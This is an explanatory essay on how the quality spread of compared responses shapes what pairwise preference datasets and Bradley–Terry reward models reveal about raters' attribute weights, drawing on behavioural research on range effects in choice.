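# How the quality spread of compared responses shapes which preferences pairwise data reveals

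## What does a set of pairwise preferences record?

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response that a rater judged better. Developers train language models on these records because much of what they want from an assistant, such as a poem about a goldfish, has no single correct answer. Most people can still pick the better of two poems. Picking is also easier than grading. A rater may be unable to say whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1, an example from Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), but have no doubt about which of two answers is safer.

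Researchers also read these records as evidence of what raters value. They look at which attributes tend to win, where an attribute is any property of a response that could affect a judgement, such as length, accuracy, tone or format. If the longer response usually wins, for example, raters seem to like length. This inference is less reliable than it looks because every label is relative. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often just the better of the answers shown, and that all of them may be right or all wrong. The attributes that appear to decide the judgements therefore depend partly on which responses were compared.

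### From prompt to label

HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, is a convenient example because it is unusually well documented. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025) took prompts from two collections of real user conversations and had two different models answer each one. They drew the models from a set of 17, ranging from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size).

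Suppose the prompt asks why the moon looks bigger near the horizon. Response 1 explains in eighty words that this is an illusion. Response 2 falsely claims, in three hundred words under tidy headings, that the atmosphere magnifies the moon. Three to five annotators compare the two. Each gives a mark from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with zero not allowed, and writes a sentence or two of justification. Wang and colleagues then keep the three marks that agree most, discard the comparison if those differ by more than two points, and round the average. Marks of −2, −2 and −1 average about −1.67, which rounds to −2, so the data record a preference for Response 1.

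Most training methods then discard the strength of the preference and keep only "chosen" and "rejected". They usually also drop comparisons whose strength rounds to zero, where raters saw no clear difference. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a later set of models trained partly on this data, reports that dropping these reduced the dataset from about 40,000 comparisons to 36,000.

The rater does not have to be human. Many developers have a second language model do the judging, and in mathematics a program can check the final answer. Some use no judge and count the larger model's response as the chosen one.

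In the moon example, the label records that Response 1 beat Response 2, but not why. The responses differed in accuracy, length and format, so a rater who dislikes headings would have chosen the same one as a rater who knows enough optics to judge accuracy. Only many comparisons in which these attributes vary separately can distinguish between those explanations.

### From labels to scores

A reward model is a model trained on comparisons to give each response a score. It is typically a language model whose last layer has been swapped for one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and labels is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the chance that $y_1$ wins is

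$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Suppose the reward model scores the short, correct moon answer 2.3 and the long, wrong one 1.2. The difference is 1.1, and $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 0.75, so the model predicts that the correct answer is preferred about three times in four. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

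Fitting means choosing scores that make the observed labels likely. For a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset. With the scores above, the loss is 0.29 if the correct answer was the chosen one and 1.39 if it was the rejected one. Training nudges the scores to bring the average down. This is ordinary logistic regression, carried out on differences between scores.

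The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 102.3 and 101.2 would fit the moon comparison exactly as well as 2.3 and 1.2, and Zhao shows that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A score of 2.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and we can't tell from the labels whether both answers in a pair were excellent or both were dreadful.

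Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, applies the same formula to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more probable the response has become since training began. DPO also depends on differences between scores, and several of the experiments on pair construction use it.

### Spread and gap, weight and importance

Two distinctions are easy to blur, and most of the confusion about what preference data reveal comes from blurring them.

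One distinction is between the quality spread of a candidate pool and the quality gap of a pair. The candidate pool is the set of responses to a prompt from which the compared pairs are drawn, and its quality spread is how widely those responses vary in quality. The quality gap is the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair. If five responses are worth 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 points out of ten, the spread is wide, but pairing the 8 with the 9 still gives a small gap. If all five were worth between 8 and 9, no pair could have a gap above one point. The spread limits how large the gap can be, and the sampling policy, the rule for which responses are generated and which are paired, determines how close the pairs come to that limit.

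Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, similarly distinguish the difference in ability between two generating models from the difference in quality within one pair. They always took the rejected solution to a maths problem from the same 3-billion-parameter model and varied the model that wrote the chosen one. A judge model rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether each step followed from the last. The average gap on that quality was 0.96 points when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen solution and 2.08 when a 49-billion-parameter model did. Because these are averages, two pairs from the same two models can still have very different gaps.

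How much a preference label can be trusted depends on the gap in quality between the two responses. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an older family of models, reports how often its helpfulness reward model picked the same winner as the human annotators. The two agreed on 80.7% of pairs in which annotators had called one response significantly better, and on 54.7% of pairs they had marked as negligibly better or unsure, where random guessing would give 50%.

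Raters' marks are a risky measure of the quality gap between two responses, because a mark near zero can mean either that the responses were similar or that the rater hedged. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the marks cluster around −2 and 2 on general, science and coding prompts, but around zero on multilingual prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been simpler, so that the models' answers differed less, or that the multilingual annotators, who came from a separate company, may hedge more.

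The other distinction is between an attribute's weight and its apparent importance. The weight is how much a one-unit difference in the attribute moves a rater's judgement. Apparent importance is how much of the variation in the dataset's judgements the attribute explains. The weight depends on the rater, while apparent importance also depends on how much the attribute varies across the pairs.

How much an attribute affects a rater's preferences depends on how much the compared responses differ in it, as well as on the weight the rater gives it. Suppose one extra point of accuracy raises a rater's score by 2, and a hundred extra words raise it by 0.5. If the differences in accuracy and length are unrelated, each attribute contributes its squared weight times the variance of its differences to the total variance in score differences. In a pool where the standard deviation of the differences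 is one point for accuracy and a hundred words for length, accuracy contributes 4 and length 0.25, so accuracy accounts for 94% of the variance. Now suppose the same rater compares responses that all come from a good model, and the standard deviation for accuracy falls to a tenth of a point. Accuracy then contributes 0.04 while length still contributes 0.25, so length accounts for 86%.

Apparent importance can even arise with no rater in the picture. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which one fixed model writes every chosen response and a smaller one writes every rejected response. Take any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points. If the chosen model shows it at rate $p_c$ and the rejected model at rate $p_r$, and the two write independently, then someone who guesses the label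 from that feature alone will be right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the larger model's answer is always preferred, and bullet points appear in 80% of its answers and 30% of the smaller model's, a guesser can predict the preferred answer 75% of the time by picking the one with bullet points and choosing at random when both or neither have them. The guesser does this even though nobody expressed a view on bullet points. Drawing responses from many models weakens the effect because the model that uses bullet points most often no longer always wins, but it doesn't help if stronger models generally use them more.

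### Where the pairs come from

The easiest way to get a pair of responses is to sample one model twice. If that model is the one being trained, the data are on-policy. Lambert says the field usually prefers on-policy data because each model has its own patterns of writing. The quality spread tends to be narrow because both responses come from the same model. How narrow it is depends on the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) reports that below a temperature threshold that differs for each model, repeated responses are largely identical and useless as pairs.

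Sampling responses from models of different strength widens the spread in quality. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes a deliberately mixed pool of five responses per prompt, sampled at several temperatures from models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The number of models matters less than how much they differ in strength. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, says that updating an older preference dataset with a better judge and newer generating models gave results no better than the old data, and sometimes worse. The team suspected that nearly all the new generators were so good that chosen and rejected responses hardly differed, so they made sure that every pool contained responses from weaker models.

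For another part of the data, the same team paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter one, about as wide a gap as anyone uses. Larger models also write more, so the responses differed in length as well as quality. In a fifth of these pairs, the chosen response was longer by at least 564 tokens (words or pieces of words). For the chat data, the team then kept only pairs whose responses differed by no more than 100 tokens, which removes most of the effect length could have on those preferences.

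A third source is selection. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and uses the best as the preferred member of a pair. The rejected member may be the worst of the N, as in *Olmo 3*, or a random lower-rated one, as in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset. Selection widens the gap without changing the model. In *Llama 2*, the top reward-model score among N samples rises as N grows, while the median stays constant. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) notes the common intuition that a larger N therefore makes better data, though its effect on the learned reward is a separate question. The gap is wide in whatever the selecting judge measures, which may not be what users value.

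Edited responses differ from all of these because a light edit changes one attribute a lot and the others hardly at all, so the edited attribute will look decisive largely because of how the pair was made. For questions about images, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes annotators correcting inaccuracies in chosen responses, and also edited versions of existing training answers that serve as rejected responses. Lambert gives the example of asking for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asking again without that condition and using the second poem as the rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) includes pairs built to differ in their number of bold sections. *Nemotron-Cascade* uses a related method to make pairs harder to tell apart. It gives a stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt, which produces a polished but bad response, and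 pairs this as the rejected response with a good one from a weaker model.

### How the pool can change what the data seem to show

An attribute that hardly differs between the paired responses cannot determine which one raters prefer, however much they care about it. If every answer in the pool is accurate, the labels will depend on length, tone or format, and the dataset will look much like one from raters who don't care about accuracy, even if these raters care about it a great deal.

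The weight people give an attribute may also change depending on what else they are looking at. This is a context effect, a change in how people judge options caused by the other options present. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists dependence on context and framing among the ways real preferences depart from the theory that justifies a single score. Where this happens, a rater shown only excellent answers in effect applies a different standard from the same rater shown answers of mixed quality.

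The last way is through fitting, which can have an effect even if raters treat each pair identically in every dataset. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) define the comparison distribution as how often each pair of responses is compared, regardless of which wins. They prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss amounts to minimising the average mismatch between the real and predicted preference rates, with each pair weighted by its frequency in that distribution. If some set of scores reproduces all the real rates, then given enough data, the frequencies do not affect the rates the model predicts for the compared pairs. Often no such scores exist. For example, raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no three scores can represent. The fitted scores then match the common pairs more closely than the rare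 ones, so a team that compared A with B most often and a team that compared C with A most often could get different rankings from the same raters.

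## How can an attribute seem to stop mattering when raters' values have not changed?

Suppose that raters' attribute weights never change, whichever responses they see. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds that the first response wins, which is the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. If each score is a weighted sum of attributes, then

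$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = \sum_k w_k d_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of attribute $k$ and $d_k$ is how much more of it $y_1$ has than $y_2$. As Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics*, fitting this model is logistic regression with the attribute differences as inputs.

### The same raters in two pools

Take the earlier example of accuracy and length again, but with format in place of length and a wider spread in accuracy to start from. Accuracy has a weight of 2 per point and format 0.5 per point, and their differences are independent. In a wide pool, the standard deviation of the differences is 2 for accuracy and 1 for format, so the variance of the log-odds is

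$$(2 \times 2)^2 + (0.5 \times 1)^2 = 16 + 0.25 = 16.25,$$

and accuracy explains 98.5% of it. In a narrow pool the standard deviation for accuracy falls to 0.1 while format varies as before. The variance is now $0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29$, and accuracy explains 13.8%.

Simple win rates show the same reversal. If the differences follow normal distributions, the more accurate response wins about 87% of comparisons in the wide pool, and the better-formatted response wins about 54%. In the narrow pool, the more accurate response wins about 54%, and the better-formatted response wins just under 60%. Yet if one response is one point more accurate and one point worse in format, the raters choose it 82% of the time in either pool.

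Format also has little influence in the narrow pool. The 13.8% is a share of only the variation that the attributes explain, but Bradley–Terry labels also depend on chance. This is equivalent to adding noise with a variance of about 3.29 to each score difference, compared with 0.29 from the attributes. With the noise included, format accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the narrow pool, and most judgements there are close to 50/50.

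Given enough data, a logistic regression that includes both differences would recover weights of 2 and 0.5 from either pool. But researchers often report the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in a feature instead. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) rescales each feature to a standard deviation of 1 before fitting. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated responses from 21 models. It similarly reports coefficients in rating points per standard deviation of a feature within a conversation.

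On that scale, accuracy's coefficient is 4 in the wide pool and 0.2 in the narrow one, while format's is 0.5 in both. Such coefficients are a reasonable way to describe what influenced the labels in one dataset, but a poor way to compare raters across datasets unless the standard deviations are also published so that readers can divide them out.

### Attributes that never differ

If all the responses are equally accurate, accuracy's term in the sum is always zero. A weight of 2 then predicts the same labels as a weight of 20 or −2, so no number of these comparisons can show which weight is correct.

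Bower and Balzano (2020) prove in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* that, with unlimited comparisons, the weights are recoverable if and only if the attribute differences span the whole attribute space, meaning that every direction in it is some combination of differences that occur in the data. This condition fails if an attribute never differs, or if two attributes always differ in a fixed proportion. For example, if every extra heading came with exactly fifty extra words, one could estimate from the labels the combined effect of a heading and its fifty words, but not the separate effect of each.

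A fitted model still assigns a weight to an attribute on which the compared responses never differ. In a linear model, each comparison moves a weight in proportion to the difference in that attribute, so this weight stays at its starting value. That value is usually at or near zero, which is also the weight the model would learn from raters who didn't care about the attribute.

Movva and colleagues use the term "measurable preferences" only for preferences about features that vary between paired responses. If both responses in a pair are always secular or always traditional, for example, the dataset can't show which of the two raters prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in practice in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using hand-picked answers to everyday prompts, and found that the values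 people preferred an answer to express varied far more than the values models expressed. When the researchers drew four responses from one model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over 21 models. For "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, the figure was 30%.

A rater with strong traditional values usually could not express them by choosing among such responses. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, but asking a model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values increased the two figures to 60% and 53%.

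### Gaps that are too wide

A gap can be too wide to be informative, because the label becomes nearly certain. The table shows this in the running example as the difference in accuracy grows. Its last column uses a formula that Shen and colleagues take from classical statistics. A comparison's information about a weight is $d^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. Higher values mean fewer comparisons are needed.

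| Accuracy lead of first response | It wins, with equal format | It wins, with format one point better | Information about accuracy's weight (equal format) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 67% | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 88% | 92% | 0.105 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 99.85% | 0.022 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 99.997% | 0.0011 |

A comparison reveals the most about accuracy's weight when one response leads by about 1.2 points, where the more accurate response wins roughly 92% of the time. A lead of 5 points reveals less than a lead of 0.1. Shen and colleagues compare such lopsided pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a newcomer, where the result reveals little about how good either player is.

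Large quality gaps hide the effects of minor attributes most. When two responses are equally accurate, a one-point advantage in format raises the chance of winning by 12 percentage points. When one response leads by three points in accuracy, the same format advantage raises it by 0.1 percentage points, and detecting the effect would take about a hundred times as many comparisons.

For the two pools as a whole, the formula implies that estimating accuracy's weight to a given precision takes about 25 times as many comparisons in the narrow pool as in the wide one. The average squared difference in accuracy is 400 times larger in the wide pool, but most of that advantage is lost because near-certain labels add little information. Estimating format's weight takes about two and a half times as many comparisons in the wide pool as in the narrow one.

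Near-certain labels also make the estimates more sensitive to small errors. Suppose a few careless clicks lower a win rate by a quarter of a percentage point. If the winning response leads by one point on accuracy, the implied weight for accuracy falls from 2 to 1.98. If it leads by three points, the weight falls to about 1.76. Bower and Balzano's upper bound on estimation error reflects this sensitivity, since it grows exponentially with the largest utility gap between any two compared items. The errors in their simulations were smaller than the bound.

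### When attributes vary together

So far the differences have been independent, but in real pools they often aren't, as when the larger of two models writes both better and longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that length is linked to judged quality in preference data generally.

Set format aside, and suppose that length has no weight at all with these raters. Its differences, in hundreds of words, have a standard deviation of 1 in both pools and correlate at 0.8 with the differences in accuracy. A researcher who can't measure accuracy fits the log-odds on length alone. In a linear fit, length's apparent weight is

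$$\hat{w}_{\text{length}} = w_{\text{length}} + w_{\text{accuracy}}\,\rho\,\frac{s_{\text{accuracy}}}{s_{\text{length}}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and each $s$ is a standard deviation. In the wide pool this gives $0 + 2 \times 0.8 \times 2 = 3.2$, and in the narrow pool it gives $0 + 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.16$. Raters who are indifferent to length thus appear to love it in one dataset and hardly notice it in the other.

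The apparent weight can change sign. If the raters mildly disliked length, with a weight of −0.5, the fitted weight would be 2.7 in the wide pool and −0.34 in the narrow one.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) calls this mechanism leakage, because the irrelevant feature picks up predictive signal from the relevant one. Leakage comes from the distribution of the pairs, so collecting more comparisons from the same distribution doesn't remove it.

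The figures of 3.2 and 0.16 are approximations, because real data contain wins and losses rather than log-odds, and logistic regression behaves differently from a linear fit. Mood explains why in *Logistic Regression*. The method assumes a fixed noise variance of 3.29. When accuracy is missing from the model, the part of accuracy that length doesn't track acts as extra noise, and the regression accommodates it by shrinking the coefficients. The linear result therefore needs an extra factor, approximately

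$$\sqrt{\frac{3.29}{3.29 + w_{\text{accuracy}}^2\, s_{\text{accuracy}}^2\,(1-\rho^2)}}.$$

The factor is about 0.60 in the wide pool, which reduces 3.2 to about 1.9. In the narrow pool it is almost exactly 1, so 0.16 barely changes. The true figure for the wide pool is probably a little below 1.9, because coefficients in Mood's simulations shrank somewhat more than the formula predicts. In one case, a true coefficient of 1 came out at 0.61 instead of the predicted 0.67.

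This shrinkage also affects attributes that are independent of the missing one. Format differences, for example, are independent of accuracy differences. If format is fitted alone, Mood's formula gives it a coefficient of about 0.21 in the wide pool and 0.50 in the narrow one. Format's weight seems to more than double only because accuracy has stopped varying.

One remedy is to report effects on the win rate instead of coefficients. *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* reports simulations in which a missing variable shrank the coefficients but did not bias the estimated effects on the outcome. Those effects still depend on the pool. One more point of format adds an average of about 4.5 percentage points to the win rate in the wide pool and about 12 in the narrow one, where more pairs are close enough for format to change which response wins.

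Measuring accuracy and including it in the regression removes the confounding only if the measurement error is small relative to the differences in accuracy. With perfect measurement, the fit would return 2 for accuracy and 0 for length in both pools. Now suppose that a judge model measures each difference in accuracy with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1 points. In the wide pool, a linear fit still gives 1.99 for accuracy and 0.02 for length. In the narrow pool, where the error is as large as the differences, the same fit gives 0.53 for accuracy and 0.12 for length. Accuracy's weight appears to have fallen by almost three quarters, even though the researcher controlled for length and the raters did not change. This version of the problem may be the easiest to miss, because the regression includes all the right variables.

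Removing the effect of length from the data has drawbacks, because raters sometimes do want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which balancing the data by length weakened the link between reward and length but also lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. Methods for separating the weight raters give an attribute from the weight it appears to have because it correlates with other attributes need variation that the original pool may not contain.

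### Weights defined over a range

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options such as cars or job offers, often rescale each attribute so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 10. An attribute's weight then represents the value of moving from worst to best. That value is the weight per unit multiplied by the range, so the weight should change when the range does. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) states that, other things being equal, the greater the range of outcomes on an attribute, the greater its weight should be.

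Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, shows what happens when someone ignores the rule. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and splits the rest equally among fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars on the shortlist cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Rescaling turns that $200 range into a full ten points, so the cheapest car wins easily, although it is no better than the others on any other attribute and worse on most. The correction multiplies each weight by the new range divided by the range for which the buyer originally set it, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The weight on price falls to 0.179, and the most expensive car, which is the best on everything else, wins by a wide margin.

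The same arithmetic applies to the raters in the running example. If we use the standard deviation in place of the range, raters with constant values should give accuracy 89% of the range-based weight in the wide pool and 29% in the narrow one. A rater who kept accuracy at 89% in the narrow pool would be treating one point of accuracy as worth 80 points of format, up from 4. Experiments suggest that people adjust their weights too little when ranges change.

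Importance ratings collected without specifying a range are therefore hard to compare with weights estimated from choices. Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts unfamiliar with the mathematics set weights from importance alone. The PRISM survey, for example, asked participants before they saw any responses how important it was that a language model be factual and informative. The 1,396 participants whom Chen and colleagues analysed gave an average rating of 88.7 out of 100. Such ratings can be sincere without indicating how often differences in factuality will determine which responses those participants later prefer.

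## Do raters weigh an attribute differently when its range changes?

The calculations above assume that raters value a point of accuracy equally in every pool, but real people may not. In an example from *A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2019), someone whose job offers range from $108,000 to $113,000 a year will probably care more about a $5,000 difference than someone whose offers range from $68,000 to $153,000. If accuracy works the same way, raters who see only good answers may care more about small errors, which would partly offset the influence that accuracy loses when it varies little. A rival theory predicts the reverse, and both theories have experimental support.

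### From range theory to attribute weights

According to range theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, people judge each item by where it falls between what they believe to be the lowest and highest values (Yeung and Soman, 2005, *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect*). An answer with three factual errors looks bad if the other answers have at most three, and quite good if some have ten. The difference between one error and three also looks smaller in the second case, because it covers less of the range. Parducci's range-frequency theory adds an effect of rank, so that a value seems smaller when most of the others exceed it.

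Range theory describes judgements of one attribute at a time. Two newer economic models extend it to trade-offs between attributes. Both replace the weighted sum used earlier with

$$\sum_k g(R_k)\, w_k d_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the person's ordinary weight for attribute $k$, $d_k$ is the difference between two options, and $R_k$ is the attribute's range across all the options under consideration, multiplied by $w_k$ to put it in units of value. The function $g$ adjusts the weight to the range. If $g$ is constant, the range has no effect.

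In Kőszegi and Szeidl's *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, $g$ rises with the range because people attend most to the attributes on which their options differ most. Suppose a laptop costs either $899 now or $39 a month for 24 months, which comes to $936. A buyer may choose the more expensive monthly plan because the single large payment attracts more attention than the small ones. Kőszegi and Szeidl also cite a study in which first-year university students expected their happiness to depend on features that varied a lot between dormitories, such as location, and not on features that varied little, such as social life. The actual happiness of older students did not show this pattern.

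In the relative thinking model of Bushong and colleagues, the weight $g$ falls as the range $R$ grows. They also require $g(R)\cdot R$ to keep rising, so a difference equal to the full range still counts for more when the range is wider.

Focusing amplifies the effect of a narrow pool on preference data, while relative thinking reduces it and could in principle cancel it. In the earlier example, which held $g$ constant, accuracy's share of the explained variance fell from 98.5% to 13.8% when its spread shrank twentyfold. If raters instead take their range $R$ from the pool, the share falls to about 0.04% when $g$ is proportional to $R$, as in a simple focusing model, and stays at 98.5% when $g$ is proportional to $1/R$, the extreme case of relative thinking.

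### When only two options are present

If a rater considers only the two responses on the screen, the range of each attribute is the difference between the responses on that attribute. Suppose one response is ahead by 4 in accuracy and behind by 1 in format, both in units of value. The table uses $g = 1/(1+d)$ for relative thinking and $g = d$ for focusing, where $d$ is the size of the difference. The overall scale of $g$ is arbitrary, so its two values are rescaled to average 1 before the win rates are computed with the Bradley–Terry formula.

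| Model | Contribution of accuracy | Contribution of format | The more accurate response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No range effect | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Relative thinking | 0.8 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Focusing | 16 | 1 | 99.8% |

Raters favour the more accurate response in every row. Somerville (2022) proves in the *Supplement to “Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice”* that with two options and two attributes, range weighting of either kind never changes which option a person prefers. But it does change how often a person who sometimes errs chooses the preferred option, and a reward model learns from those frequencies. A win rate of 70% implies a score difference of about 0.86, even though the underlying difference in value is 3.

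With three attributes, the preference itself can reverse. Suppose one response is better by 6 in accuracy, and the other is better by 3 in format and 2 in tone. The more accurate response is better overall by one unit, but a relative thinker with the same $g$ values its advantage at 0.86 and the other two advantages at a combined 1.42, and so chooses the less accurate response. Focusing can produce the opposite mistake. If the accuracy advantage were only 4, the more accurate response would be worse overall, but a focuser would still prefer it by 16 to 13. Bushong and colleagues describe relative thinkers as generally too sensitive to the number of advantages and not sensitive enough to their size. In preference data, this would favour responses that are slightly better in many ways over responses that are much better in one.

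The same model allows preferences that no set of scores can represent. Suppose response A has 2 points of accuracy and 2 of tone, B has 4 of accuracy, and C has 4 of format. A relative thinker is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but prefers A to C. To fit the two indifferences, the Bradley–Terry model would have to give all three the same score, so it could not also fit the preference for A over C.

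Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization*, use a different formula, in which a person perceives an amount $a$ next to an amount $b$ as $a/(a+b)$, so the perceived difference is $(a-b)/(a+b)$. If length worked this way, 300 words against 100 would give a difference of 0.5, while 1,300 against 1,100 would give 0.08, though both gaps are 200 words. The effect of a gap would depend on how long the responses in the pool are, as well as on how much their lengths vary.

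### Experiments with prices and paid work

The main experiments concern products, jobs and money. None asked people to compare written answers, so applying the results to raters of language models is an extrapolation. The experiments also had to give participants something besides two options, because an attribute's range in an isolated pair is the difference between the two options, and changing one changes the other.

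Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, tested the two models in a laboratory. Each of 150 participants made 18 choices, some of which led to real purchases. The 20 products came in a better and a worse version, such as 300 or 100 chocolate truffles, and participants could buy either version or neither. They also stated separately how much each version was worth to them. In some choices, the better version cost more than it was worth to the participant. Raising its price further should not affect whether someone buys the worse version, but it widens the range of prices. Participants bought more when the range widened, as relative thinking predicts. The average participant would pay around 17% more when a seemingly irrelevant option was added.

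Somerville also estimated the size of the effect, using $g = R^{\gamma}$. A $\gamma$ of zero means no range effect, a positive value means focusing, and −1 is the extreme case of relative thinking. The estimate was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to −0.26. Separate estimates for each participant were negative in about three quarters of cases. If raters behaved like these shoppers and took their range from the pool, a twentyfold fall in the spread of accuracy would multiply its weight per point by about 2.8. Accuracy would then explain about 55% of the variance in the narrow pool instead of 13.8%, but it would still seem much less important than in the wide pool.

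Bushong and colleagues found relative thinking in paid work, where people seemed to care less about whichever attribute had the wider range. They asked 570 online workers to rank four jobs, two of which were the same for everyone: counting symbols in 14 images for $2.20, and in 18 images for $2.80. The other two jobs widened the range of work to between 2 and 30 images for some workers, and the range of pay to between $0.50 and $4.50 for the rest, without changing the averages. When the amount of work varied widely, 46.3% preferred the longer, better-paid shared job, compared with 35.5% when pay varied widely.

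*Range Effects in Economic Choice* (Bondi, Csaba and colleagues, 2025) failed to reproduce this in a larger experiment with a very similar design and 1,603 participants. With two attributes, the share who preferred the shorter job was almost the same when work varied widely (48.1%) as when pay did (47.3%). For half of the participants, every job also included two other kinds of task, making four attributes in total. In this group, 43.4% preferred the job with less counting when the amount of counting varied widely, and 30.5% did when pay varied widely. They gave more weight to the attribute with the wider range, which is called focusing. In a follow-up with two attributes, a small bonus for deciding within 30 seconds also produced focusing, with shares of 59.1% and 49.6%.

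Bondi and colleagues think that people who can't consider every attribute attend to the ones that vary most, an idea Bushong and colleagues had already suggested. Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström also found focusing in *Differences Attract*, in choices between streams of payments, though Bondi and colleagues report that the effect weakened when participants had to wait before answering. Nobody has a good explanation for the conflicting results with two attributes. The earlier participants decided in about half the time, but this doesn't seem to explain the conflict, because time pressure in the later study led to focusing rather than relative thinking.

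Written responses differ in many attributes, and raters often work quickly. Both conditions favoured focusing in these experiments, so focusing may be the better guess for long answers. If so, a narrow pool would reduce accuracy's influence even more than the arithmetic implies. This guess is weak, because reading two essays is very different from comparing four numbers per job. Features of the pool other than its range may also matter. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, changed people's choices by adding an option inside the existing range.

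### Weights that people state

Decision analysts have studied ranges mostly by asking people how much weight they give to going from an attribute's worst level to its best, which ought to grow with the range. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments with three methods. When people rated importance directly, the range had no effect on the weights. When people judged trade-offs, or compared the value of swings from worst to best, they gave more weight to wider ranges, but the increase was smaller than it should have been. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found too little adjustment with both methods they tested.

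If the stated weight rises too little when a range widens, the weight per unit falls. For example, if the range triples and the stated weight only doubles, each unit counts for a third less than before. This resembles relative thinking, but it could also come from people answering a question about importance without considering the range, so it is weaker evidence about how the same people would choose between two options.

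Verlegh, Schifferstein and Wittink (2001), in *Range And Number-Of-Levels Effects In Derived And Stated Measures Of Attribute Importance*, found that an attribute's range affected all five measures of importance they compared. One was graded paired comparison, in which people indicate how strongly they prefer one of two options, much as the HelpSteer3-Preference annotators did. Another was self-reported importance, and that result conflicts with the finding that direct ratings ignore the range. Several of the measures would change with the range even if the weight per unit stayed the same, so the result alone does not show a context effect.

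A second result from Verlegh and colleagues is harder to explain with fixed weights. They used conjoint analysis, which infers an attribute's importance from people's evaluations of whole products, and found that adding two intermediate levels of an attribute changed its estimated importance about as much as tripling its range did. They attribute this to people's tendency to spread their evaluations evenly over the available scale. A pool of responses with many grades of accuracy might therefore make accuracy look more important than a pool of plainly right and plainly wrong responses, even if the best and worst responses were the same in both.

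### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

Attributes that are hard to evaluate alone gain weight in a side-by-side comparison. In an experiment by the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee, people said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was in perfect condition, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. The intact dictionary got higher offers when each person saw only one, but people who saw both would pay more for the larger one. A torn cover is obviously a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000. Hsee used the term "evaluability" for how easily people can judge an attribute on its own.

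Completeness in written answers is probably easier to judge by comparison. A rater who reads one list of six side effects may not realize it is short, but will notice if the other response lists eleven. Comparison helps less with accuracy. If two responses contradict each other about tax law, the rater can tell that one is wrong, but not which one.

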